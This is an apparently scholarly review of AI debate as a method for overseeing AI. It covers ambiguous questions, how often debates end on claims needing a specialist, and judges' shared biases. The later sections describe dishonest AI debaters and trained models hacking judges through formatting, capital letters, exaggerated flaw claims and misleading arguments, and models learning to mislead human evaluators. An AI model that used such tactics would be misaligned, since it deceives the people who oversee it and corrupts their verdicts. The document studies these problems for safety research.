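Nobody can copy a human debater, so experiments with people need a substitute. In one version, the debaters replay the debate from an earlier round whenever an answer surprises the opponent, which works only if both act in good faith. In another, each debater has a partner who leaves the room and later answers the question knowing only what happened before they left. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version. A commenter pointed out that a debater could ask something so obscure that two honest partners would probably answer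 differently.

### Letting someone else define the question

Cross-examination establishes what Alice meant, but the judge may also need to know what the original question meant. Someone with no stake in the verdict could define it, most obviously the person who asked it. In the comments under the write-up, one of its authors suggested that a question should mean whatever a snapshot of the questioner, taken when they wrote it, would say they had meant.

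The author was fairly comfortable with this for questions that debaters write during a debate, but less sure for the main question, particularly about whether its meaning could include things the questioner didn't know when asking. The ADHD patient, for example, might have been unable to say what "regulating" meant, and seems to have cared more about getting the medication to work, which a faithful definition of the patient's words would miss. Joseph and colleagues think an adviser should ask such a person clarifying questions, but they found that knowing which questions to ask takes considerable medical expertise. A neutral person without it might not notice that anything was unclear.

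Even carefully prepared questions can be ambiguous. Barnes and colleagues took theirs from a book of physics puzzles and wanted each to have one clearly right answer. While building the dishonest case, they discovered that several promising questions were underspecified and that a different answer to each was quite reasonable. Writing the dishonest argument first may be a good way to test a definition.

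Written guidelines offer some evidence of how much a neutral definition can help. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) had people check AI-written claims about customer-service calls, such as a claim that a customer was frustrated. With no guidance, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.28. A guideline on how to split a claim and what evidence each part needed raised this to 0.58. Kappa reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed 84 claims that people could reasonably judge either way, leaving 410.

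The guideline helped a lot, but the annotators still could not settle about one claim in six, even after discussing it. For example, they could not settle whether a customer who said she was "concerned" about a missing insurance card was frustrated. Researchers building a test can discard such claims, but a debate that ends on one needs a rule for handling it, such as declaring a draw. A dishonest debater who is losing would then try to steer the debate towards such claims.

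### Asking which answer is better

Some claims fit neither "true" nor "false". France has no king, so it's unclear what a judge should do with "The King of France is bald". Barnes and Christiano therefore changed the judge's task in 2020. They had the judge choose the better of two answers to a question instead of ruling on whether a claim was true. A debater could then answer that France has no king, which would make the judge's choice easy.

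This also helps with claims that leave out a condition. If Alice says the legal drinking age is 18, Bob can answer that it is 18 in the UK and 21 in the US. The judge doesn't have to decide which country Alice had in mind, because Bob's answer is more useful either way.

The medical experts' behaviour gives some reason to think people would agree more often under this rule. Joseph and colleagues noticed that experts who chose different labels often wrote similar explanations, and accepted each other's explanations as valid. The experts might have agreed that the best answer about pineapple juice is that it may help a little, but more slowly than proper treatment. The study didn't ask them to compare answers, so this is a guess.

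Barnes and Christiano kept cross-examination because choosing the better answer doesn't stop a debater from using an ambiguous word in her own. They also found that a set of true answers can leave a false impression, so they let the debaters argue about which main answer was better in light of everything said in the round. To settle that question, the judge must again weigh a larger part of the argument rather than a single fact.

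When debaters answer with probabilities, the judge needs to do more than choose between them. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Bob honestly says 98%, while Alice overstates it as 99.99%. If the judge favours whichever debater gave the actual outcome a higher probability, Alice will win 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced this rule with a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily enough to make honesty the best strategy.

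The judge must still decide what makes an answer better. A short answer that is nearly right may be more useful to a traveller than a precise one full of exceptions, while a lawyer would want the exceptions. If the person who asked didn't say which they wanted, two careful judges can prefer different answers.

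## How often an argument ends in a claim that needs a specialist

Some leaf claims have a clear meaning and a correct answer, but a careful layperson can't settle them in the time allowed, even with the cited evidence at hand. These are specialist claims. Nobody seems to have counted how often arguments end in one. Experiments with lay judges on technical topics, such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measure accuracy on whole questions, so the share of arguments that end in a specialist claim has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

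The share of debates that end in a specialist claim limits how accurate debate can be. Suppose a judge rules correctly on every ordinary claim and tosses a coin on every specialist claim. The judge will be right more than 90% of the time only if fewer than one debate in five ends in a specialist claim.

### Physics puzzles for judges who don't know physics

Barnes and colleagues aimed for that 90% in their 2019 physics debates, with ten minutes per verdict. They had also tried debates about a text that only the debaters could read, but settled on physics because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, as the subject of a real debate between advanced AI systems might be. Their puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

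The researchers looked for puzzles that attentive people often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, and avoided any that one simple argument would settle. A question about slinky springs gave them trouble because videos clearly show what the spring does, but none of the debaters could explain why. The puzzles therefore probably led to specialist claims more often than ordinary questions would, while leaving out things that experts know only from observation.

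In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers read the transcripts. Barnes and colleagues planned to compare the workers' verdicts with the guesses they made before reading anything and the answers they gave after reading one explanation, which could be right or wrong. But the workers rushed. The researchers then brought in judges they describe as very smart and motivated. These judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

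No accuracy figures were published for these sessions. The judges' ignorance of physics was only part of the trouble. Dishonest debaters also dodged questions, and they split the problem in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. A judge who knew the subject might have noticed the misleading split, but checking the individual claims would not have revealed it.

By 2020 the researchers were screening judges, who had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This is a sensible way to find careful laypeople, and it makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the difficulties that remained.

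Barnes and Christiano published parts of two honest argument trees from this work. Each tree had about 30 nodes with less than half of it written out. The debaters attached probabilities to their claims, and in their largest disagreement on a leaf, one side put the claim at about 100% and the other at 96%.

Such a small gap makes the judge's job harder. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9%, the dishonest one says 96%, and a logarithmic scoring rule decides who gave the better answer. The judge should favour the honest debater only if the judge thinks the claim is at least 98.9% likely. This is why Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be 99% sure. A layperson may well be able to see that a claim about buoyancy is probably true, but being justifiably 99% sure is much harder. In the hidden-text debates, even judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.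 Some claims therefore need a specialist only because the judge has to be so certain to reach the right verdict.

### One claim about an iceberg

One claim in the iceberg debate is that letting the air out of the bubble doesn't change how much water the iceberg displaces. A single citation can give the judge Archimedes' principle, that a floating object displaces its own weight of water.

To apply the principle, the judge also has to understand that the amount of water a floating object displaces depends on its weight, not its size. Otherwise the dishonest debater's claim that the tub overflows sounds like common sense.

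Suppose the dishonest debater objects that air weighs something, so the iceberg gets lighter when the air leaves. The objection is correct, but the effect is tiny, because a litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams and a litre of water about 1,000. There are other complications of the same size. Barnes and colleagues point out that the iceberg's "weight" could mean its mass times gravity or the force with which it presses down, and that these differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. A physicist would ignore all of this without hesitation. The judge has to decide whether a correct objection matters, and can't look up a full list of the effects that are safe to ignore in this kind of puzzle.

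Something similar happened in another tree, about three icebergs, which had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Barnes and Christiano expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on the ninth node, because they hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes could support it. The honest debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, namely gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air. Whether a debate ends in a specialist claim therefore depends partly on how skilfully the honest debater splits the argument. A better split would help the judge here, but it would add to an already long argument.

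### What laypeople miss even when they can search

GPQA is a 2023 test of graduate-level science questions, written so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs got 65% right, while skilled non-experts with web access got 34%. Each question has four options, so if everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, the experts knew 53% of the answers and the non-experts 12%. On that assumption, at least four questions in ten needed a specialist.

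That is a high estimate for leaf claims. The questions are whole problems, which the test's designers chose because searching doesn't help, and no debater was there to break a problem up or point to the relevant page. Still, the comparison shows that a capable person with a search engine can be close to guessing. The best AI system now scores 96.3% on the 198 hardest questions, so an AI debater could easily have a correct answer that its judge can't look up.

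Medical questions give a smaller gap. For Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedHalu*, 30 people with degrees in health or medicine and 30 people without any such background looked for false content in AI answers to patients' questions. Each person had two hours for 50 answers, or 2.4 minutes per answer. The questions came from three collections:

| Source of the questions | People with medical training | Laypeople |
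|---|---|---|
| Questions that medical experts wrote from health articles | 81% | 67% |
| Questions about medicines | 73% | 58% |
| Longer questions that the public sent to a US medical library | 59% | 51% |

On at least 8% to 15% of the answers, then, someone with training was right where a layperson was wrong. The accuracy levels are less informative than the gaps between the groups, because about three-quarters of the answers in the full collection were false. A person who called every answer false would have beaten the laypeople on all three sets and the trained group on two. Agarwal and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83 between the medical experts and the intended labels, which is hard to reconcile with accuracies this low.

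Many of these answers could be judged without medical knowledge. When someone asked what damage hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum, the answer only urged them to be careful, and anyone can see that this doesn't answer the question. Another answer said that pneumonia is mainly caused by long exposure to cold, which many laypeople believe. If the researchers had tested only claims like the one about pneumonia, the gap would probably have been wider. The trained group also said they checked answers against trusted sites such as the British health service's, so some of their advantage may have come from knowing where to look.

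### Specialists in their own field

Specialists also get many claims wrong, so replacing the layperson with a specialist doesn't fully solve the problem. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each researcher proposed six questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. AI systems wrote a report on each question, and the researcher picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

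A quarter of the claims the researchers checked were hidden tests with known answers. Huang and colleagues made the false ones by altering real sentences from the reports, for example by crediting a finding to the wrong source, reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The researchers knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They judged 60.8% of the tests correctly.

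The final test set contained 143 hidden claims, of which 120 were false and 23 were true. With 60.8% accuracy, the researchers misjudged 56 of them. At most 23 of these mistakes were rejections of true claims, so the researchers accepted between 33 (28%) and 56 (47%) of the 120 false claims. Yet they had reported high confidence in their verdicts.

The task was harder than judging a leaf in a debate. Each claim was a full sentence, which counted as unsupported if any part of it was unsupported. Nobody pointed to the suspicious part, and checking a claim could mean reading several papers. Huang and colleagues had also selected important and risky claims. In total, experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, well over the ten minutes the physics judges had.

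It also matters which specialist checks the claim. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered the same 600 multiple-choice questions and averaged 73.3%, but one of them reached 94.1% on questions from his own area. When two or three of the eight missed a question, they usually picked different wrong answers, so the errors more likely came from gaps in each person's knowledge than from misleading questions. A debate scheme that sends chemistry claims to "a chemist" would still send many of them to someone with only partial expertise in the relevant area.

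Specialists can also disagree because some apply a standard more strictly than others. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), subject specialists with fact-checking experience labelled about 300 claims from AI answers about politics as true or false. Their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.39. If they called about a fifth of the claims false, two specialists agreed on roughly 80% of all the claims, compared with 68% by chance. Judging by their written reasons, most of the disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. The specialists could agree about which states had said so and still disagree about whether that amounted to most of them. More expertise wouldn't settle this, so a count of claims that need a specialist has to leave such cases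 out.

### Missing facts, concepts and experience

A layperson who can't settle a claim may lack a fact, a concept or experience, and the remedy is different for each.

A citation can often supply a missing fact, such as the flight's departure date or the line about Pashkov's invoice. If the citation is enough to settle the leaf, the leaf doesn't need a specialist. Even the researchers in Huang and colleagues' study seem to have lacked evidence more than ability. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three further rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI agents, though the extra time they spent on the claims may explain part of the gain.

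Sometimes no study has tested a claim. One person in the study of health claims by Joseph and colleagues asked whether grapefruit changes how two epilepsy medicines work. No clinical trial had tested the combination, and it might not be practical to run one. Other claims may lack trials because the treatment would be unethical to test or the result would be of no use to medicine. In the final round, 20 of the experts' 25 verdicts were that none of the trials they were shown was relevant, even though the researchers had tried to filter out claims that trials couldn't address.

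Even when there is a trial to cite, someone has to decide whether it bears on the claim. The experts agreed fairly well on whether a trial tested the relevant treatment (kappa = 0.71) but poorly on whether it measured the relevant outcome (kappa = 0.20). A layperson with the same summary would presumably do no better.

Teaching a judge a missing concept takes longer. The judge has to learn what displacement means before using Archimedes' principle, and ten minutes may not be enough. The time seems more reasonable when the judge can reuse the lesson. In a tree with 30 nodes about icebergs, an hour spent on buoyancy could help with many leaves. But if a dishonest debater gives the lesson, the judge may learn the misleading way of splitting the problem that spoiled the early physics debates.

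But the judge doesn't need to learn enough to solve the problem alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had language models judge answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a second model (the critic) said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the stronger model could solve 62.5%. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 points on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

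The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it said. For example, a critic could point to an input on which the program failed, and the judge could try it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less with a critic than without one. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't say which mattered more, and five pairings of language models are weak evidence about people. But the result fits the iceberg example, in that an expert's objection helps when the expert can turn it into something the judge can check, and otherwise leaves the judge with one expert's word against another's.

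In these experiments, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If the same is true of people, longer debates won't do much to teach judges the concepts they lack.

Experience is the hardest kind of expertise to pass on to a judge. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) summarises research in which experts recognise patterns they have learned through long practice, and cites radiologists who are more than 90% accurate within their specialty. A debater can cite a radiology textbook and explain what a shadow on a scan means, but can't give the judge the experience of having seen thousands of scans.

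Barnes gives an example from physics, in which she played both debaters. The question was which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, which made it an early case of the obfuscated arguments problem. Physicists have good reason to trust the perpetual motion argument over a calculation that seems to contradict it, since such calculations have always turned out to contain an error. A layperson who sees two plausible arguments can't draw on that history.

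Specialists can also disagree when they judge from experience. Joseph and colleagues let their clinicians give a second verdict on each claim based on their own expertise instead of the trials. Agreement between these verdicts, measured by kappa, was −0.18, slightly worse than chance. With only five claims, the figure means little by itself, but it doesn't support the hope that clinical experience settles what the trials leave open.

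### A guess for three questions

The table shows how ten leaves might divide for each of three questions: one about a text, one about physics and one about medicine. The numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and building the trees differently would change them.

| Question | Layperson needs no help | Needs a fact | Needs a concept | Needs experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did Pashkov sell the ammunition? | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
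| What happens to the water level when the ice cube melts? | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Does grapefruit affect this epilepsy medicine? | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All but two of the story's leaves are about what somebody said or did, and a quote supplies the answer. The other two need only ordinary knowledge of people, such as why someone would leave another man's invoice in a stolen car. A question about a legal contract would also be about a text, but more of its leaves would fall in the other columns.

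The physics tree has few facts to look up, such as the density of ice. Half of its leaves apply a concept such as displacement, and one requires judging whether it is safe to ignore the weight of the air. In the medical tree, a judge can look up in a leaflet which interactions the manufacturer warns about. Understanding why grapefruit affects only some medicines takes a concept, namely that it blocks an enzyme that breaks some of them down. Judging whether a patient's extra seizures are more likely to come from the grapefruit or the illness takes clinical experience.

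If citations supply the missing facts, six of the ten physics leaves and five of the ten medical ones still need a specialist. If debates ended on a random leaf, a judge who tossed a coin on those and got the rest right would be correct 70% of the time in physics and 75% in medicine. If the judge then took a course that taught all five physics concepts, only one physics leaf would still need a specialist, and accuracy on a random physics leaf would rise to 95%.

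But the debaters influence which leaf a debate ends on. If the dishonest debater can steer every debate to the one leaf about neglecting the air, the judge is back to 50%, whether or not they took the course. Barnes and colleagues tested their rules under roughly this condition. They let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue, so that they wouldn't overestimate how well debate worked. In the 2020 rules, a debater who wanted to choose had to give up a small part of their score, and chance decided when both were willing to do so. An honest debater can then sometimes steer back towards a claim that the judge understands. The share of specialist claims in a tree could therefore be very different from the share of debates that end in one.

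### How to measure the share

A study could measure both shares with methods these researchers have already used. Experts would build argument trees for questions with known answers in several fields, then debate the questions, with one side trying to win with a wrong answer. The researchers would record the claim on which each debate ended and draw a random leaf from the same tree. A panel with unlimited time could establish whether each leaf was true. If too few were false, the researchers could plant errors, as Huang and colleagues did, aiming for an even split of true and false leaves so that rejecting everything wouldn't earn a high score.

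Four groups would then judge the same leaves, with ten minutes for each:

- laypeople who see only the claim and the debaters' last exchange
- laypeople who also have the cited evidence and a search engine
- laypeople who have all of that and have taken a short course on the concepts involved
- specialists in the exact area, with the same evidence

Barnes and Christiano's screening test would keep careless people out of the first three groups. The chemists' results show why the specialists' field should closely match the claim.

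Suppose the second group is right 80% of the time, the third 85% and the specialists 95%. If people guess at random on the true-or-false claims they can't settle, they will get half of those right. So the laypeople with evidence settled 60% of the leaves, the course raised this to 70%, and the specialists settled 90%. About 30% of the leaves would then be specialist claims. A third of these needed concepts that the course could teach, and the rest needed something it couldn't. Nobody could settle the remaining 10% of the leaves in ten minutes. The calculation fails if laypeople hold a false belief about a claim instead of guessing, as many might about pneumonia and the cold, so the researchers should look separately at any leaf on which laypeople do worse than chance.

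The researchers would also have to keep disputes about standards out of the count. Each claim could state its standard, for instance that "most states" means more than half of the UN's members. Judges would give a reason with each verdict, as Wilde and colleagues' specialists did, and the researchers would exclude claims on which the specialists agreed about the facts but not the threshold.

The workload seems manageable. If the true share is around 20%, classifying 250 leaves without error would estimate it to within about five percentage points. Having ten laypeople from each of the three groups judge every leaf would take 1,250 hours, and having three specialists judge each leaf would take another 125. The courses, the debates and the panel would add to this. The researchers would probably also need more leaves, because leaves from the same tree tend to depend on the same concepts and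 real verdicts are noisy.

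## Whether judges make the same mistakes and debaters can exploit them

If judges guess at random on claims they can't settle, a dishonest debater wins half of the debates that end on one. The debater wins more often by ending on a claim that most judges get wrong. If seven in ten judges believe that cold weather causes pneumonia, a debater who ends a debate on that claim wins 70% of the time, and many of the judges will feel sure of their verdict. How often dishonest debaters win therefore depends on whether judges get the same claims wrong, as well as on how often they are wrong.

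### How training finds a shared mistake

A debater doesn't need to understand its judges to find such claims, because training makes winning arguments more common. Suppose dishonest arguments usually win 20% of the time, but one kind wins 90% of the time because nearly all judges share the mistake it relies on. At first, the dishonest debater uses this kind in 1% of debates. If each round of training adjusts each kind's share of the debater's arguments in proportion to how often it wins, this kind makes up 17% of the arguments after two rounds and 95% after five. The dishonest debater's win rate rises from 21% to 86%, although the judges are no worse than before. If the judges had made their mistakes at random, no kind of argument would have won more often than the others, and the win rate would have stayed at 20%.

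*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic beliefs, limited attention and cognitive biases among the sources of systematic error. A debater who doesn't know the judge can't easily exploit an idiosyncratic belief, but limited attention affects everyone.

Judge hacking means winning a verdict by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of by being right. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compared it to exploiting a bug in the debate's software. A debater might even try bribes or threats, which could work if the judge believed them, even if the debater couldn't carry them out. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that researchers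 should test judges on the worst claims a debater could steer them to. Most experiments measure accuracy on average claims instead. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues put biased judgment first among five bottlenecks in human supervision and call the psychology of these judgments "strikingly under-examined".

The clearest demonstration of judge hacking comes from AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, August 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. The researchers knew the correct answers but rewarded the model only for convincing an AI judge. In every set-up without an opponent, the model learned to hack the judge. Its reward kept rising, while its accuracy rose and then fell. According to the paper of the same name (2026), the researchers had instructed the judge to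 ignore persuasive language and warned it that the model might cite results that don't exist.

When a second model, Bob, criticised each solution by the first model, Alice, before the judge ruled, Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy from training on the judge's verdicts alone and the peak from training on the correct answers. But Bob learned to exploit the judge too, using bold type and capital letters and insisting that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit on the length of Bob's critiques, so the researchers kept the limit, though they worry that it may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

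*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* found a similar benefit in an experiment with images. As the consultant became more capable, it led a fixed AI judge to worse verdicts, while accuracy in debate stayed flat. Debate was barely better than combining the judge's verdicts on random parts of the image, so the opponent seems to have helped mainly by limiting judge hacking.

Training can exploit human judges too, though they may be less swayed by capital letters. tianpan.co's *LLM-as-Judge Adversarial Failures* (2026), a blog post, summarises research in which people accepted 41.0% of a model's incorrect answers before it was trained on human approval and 65.1% afterwards. The post doesn't name the study, but the figures appear to come from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). If so, the evaluators had no opposing debater to help them, so their position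 was closer to consultancy than to debate.

### Rhetorical tricks in detective stories

Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric sways human judges when the debater has an opponent. They used four short mysteries with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often blamed. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and chose which suspect they thought was guilty. They earned a small bonus for a correct answer.

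In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick. That side kept returning to a framing from its opening statement (anchoring), argued with fallacies, used technical-sounding language, or wrote at greater length. The researchers assigned the trick to the side accusing the culprit in half of these debates and to the other side in the rest.

The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. Between 72 and 76 people judged debates with each trick, which was too few to show that any single trick worked.

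The 8.6 points are half the difference between the first speaker's win rate when it used a trick (66.9%) and when its opponent did (49.7%). But the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts when neither side used a trick. Compared with that rate, using a trick gained the first speaker nothing and the second speaker about 21 points. This imbalance could be partly chance, because only 72 verdicts came from debates without tricks.

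Judges got 190 of the 369 verdicts right (51.5%), about the same as chance, and did no better when neither side used a trick. The published figures imply that accuracy was roughly 60% when the honest side used a trick and 43% when the dishonest side did, so the tricks seem to have helped true and false accusations about equally.

Average accuracy was near chance, but results varied widely between stories. Among the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy ranged from 72% for "Our Quarterback Is Missing" to 29% for "The Missing Briefcase", where a majority vote would have convicted the innocent suspect. People who guessed would have been right about half the time, so most of those who got the briefcase story wrong were probably misled in a similar way.

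"The Diamond Necklace" illustrates such a mistake. A necklace disappears during a party, and many judges suspected a colonel because his suit had large pockets. The better clue was the marks that another guest's pointed heels left in the carpet. Of the 34 people who relied mainly on physical evidence, 29 named the right suspect, compared with two of the 13 who relied on who had the opportunity. A dishonest debater could exploit this just by keeping the judge's attention on the pockets, without using fallacies or jargon.

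Judges were also right more often when the honest side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of speaking first. But they never changed the speaking order within a story, so the stories where the honest side spoke first may just have been easier. These seem to have included the quarterback and necklace stories, the two on which people were most accurate.

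People were bad at noticing the tricks. When asked afterwards, 55% of those who had read a debate with a trick said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% of those who had read a debate without one. The 30% who correctly identified the side using the trick had voted for that side less often than the others (48% compared with 63%). This could mean that spotting a trick protects a judge, or that people tend to call the side they voted against biased. Those who identified the side using the trick were no more accurate about the culprit.

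The 8.6 points are hard to apply to a trained debater because of how the researchers selected the debates. They kept a debate with a trick only if the trick had swayed at least one of six language models towards the side using it and none towards the other side. The figure therefore describes rhetoric that had already worked on a judge, which has more effect than ordinary differences in style. But a debater trained on thousands of human verdicts could select its arguments far more thoroughly than the researchers did.

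The other feature gives the tricks an advantage. To keep the comparison clean, the researchers changed only the speeches of the side using the trick, so its opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or complain that the jargon added nothing. The study therefore shows how tricks work when the opponent doesn't respond to them, but the case for debate depends on that response.

### Beliefs that judges bring with them

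Opponents did respond to each other in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues. They screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges ruled on claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. They gave an initial verdict, read three rounds of argument from copies of GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions, and then gave a final verdict. A session took about 11 minutes. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

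Over 448 sessions, debate raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over another 448 sessions, consultancy changed it by −1.3 points, to 60.0%. The results differed between the two groups of judges:

| Judges and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
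| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical ones, though the smaller difference is not statistically significant. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by almost the same amount. The advantage over consultancy differed because consultants made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

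The two groups also started out only about two points apart in the debate sessions, so believing in the scientific consensus did little to help people judge these claims. The claims people got wrong mostly weren't ones that divided the two groups, which makes the experiment a weaker test of shared beliefs than its design suggests.

An opposing debater can protect a judge's correct beliefs, but can also protect false ones. Mainstream judges who started with the correct answer gave it up in 60% of sessions when a consultant argued against it, but in only about 13% of debates. Those who started with the wrong answer corrected it in 78% of sessions when a consultant argued for the right one, but in only about 43% of debates, where a second debater defended their original view.

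Firmly held mistakes were the hardest to correct. Across both groups, judges who started out wrong changed to the right answer in 61.5% of debates when they had little confidence, 50% when they had moderate confidence, and 33.3% when they were at least 70% confident. A dishonest debater would therefore do best with a false claim that many judges already firmly believe. On these figures, the honest debater would fail to change such a judge's mind about two times in three, even with three rounds to explain the mistake.

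*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, reports a more hopeful result with newer debaters. They wrote claims about ten scientific and technical developments, and about half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%.

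The debate group was ten points behind the consultancy group before reading any arguments, so some of its gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. Its final accuracy was also not far above chance. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters had to defend assigned statements, so the experiment doesn't show how judges would do against debaters who could look for the most misleading claims.

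### When every judge trusts the same adviser

Judges who know nothing about a subject have no false belief for a debater to exploit, but they can still all make the same mistakes if they trust the same source. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 UK freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

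Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. After spending about 20 minutes researching each question online, without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. Half of the participants also received research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

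The research questions didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Both groups would have done slightly better, at 75%, by accepting GPT-4's answer every time.

Participants had good reason to expect errors and plenty of time to find them. Yet after their research, they were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even on the 12 questions it had got wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions, so the research helped somewhat. But many participants treated a failure to find a contradiction as support for the answer. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

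If everyone defers to the same adviser, they all repeat the adviser's 12 mistakes. In a debate, an opponent who knew the correct answer could show the judge the contradiction that these participants failed to find. Recchia and colleagues didn't test such a debate, and they caution that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods.

Recchia and colleagues tried a simple version of debate in an earlier experiment with 192 people. Participants could chat with an AI model before answering four questions each, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. People who only chatted were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model, which was right 75% of the time. Those who also read both arguments were right 73% of the time. In the extended version of the paper, they report that reading both arguments helped on the questions the model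 got wrong, which matter most for oversight.

Recchia and colleagues also looked again at a 2022 experiment that had seemed a good sign for oversight, because people chatting with a model did better on exam questions than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who got the right answer had shorter conversations than those who got it wrong. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can't catch a model's mistakes on questions that people can't answer themselves.

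Deference could also affect debates, because a judge may know or guess which answer the system would give outside the debate. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a judge who must decide whether a powerful AI system is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. The judge may already be inclined to believe the system, because it is usually right about other things and the judge's employer wants good news. An honest debater arguing that the system is unsafe would then have to overcome a belief that most judges share.

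### How much a trained debater could gain

The effects measured so far are moderate. In the hidden-text debates between people, judges were right 84% of the time. If the tricks reduced the odds of a correct verdict by the same factor there as in the detective stories, a dishonest debater who used one would lower accuracy to about 78%. That would be a serious loss over thousands of verdicts, but most would still be correct.

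An honest debater can learn the same tricks. If both sides write at length and use jargon, much of the advantage should cancel out, since the tricks seem to have helped true and false accusations about equally. The judge would then have a longer and more confusing debate to read, but no particular reason to favour the lie. False beliefs that judges share help only the side whose answer fits them, so their effect doesn't cancel out. They are probably the greater danger, and the study of COVID-19 claims suggests that an opponent's explanation often fails to correct the most firmly held ones.

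Rhetoric also seems to have caused few of the errors in hidden-text debates. Michael and colleagues attributed 8% of the mistaken human debates, or two debates out of 154, to the judge's bias or to persuasive style. The count may be too low, since a trick that works well may leave no trace in the transcript. The debaters also had much less opportunity to learn what fooled their judges than a system that trains on every verdict would have.

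Training the judges might also help. The participants in the detective study were ordinary online workers who had done one practice round. Experience of judging or taking part in debates made no clear difference to their accuracy, and people who said they knew the relevant bias well followed it as often as anyone else. But knowing about a bias is different from practising how to resist it. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that would make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before ruling, as researchers have proposed for judges in court. They haven't tested the checklists in debates.

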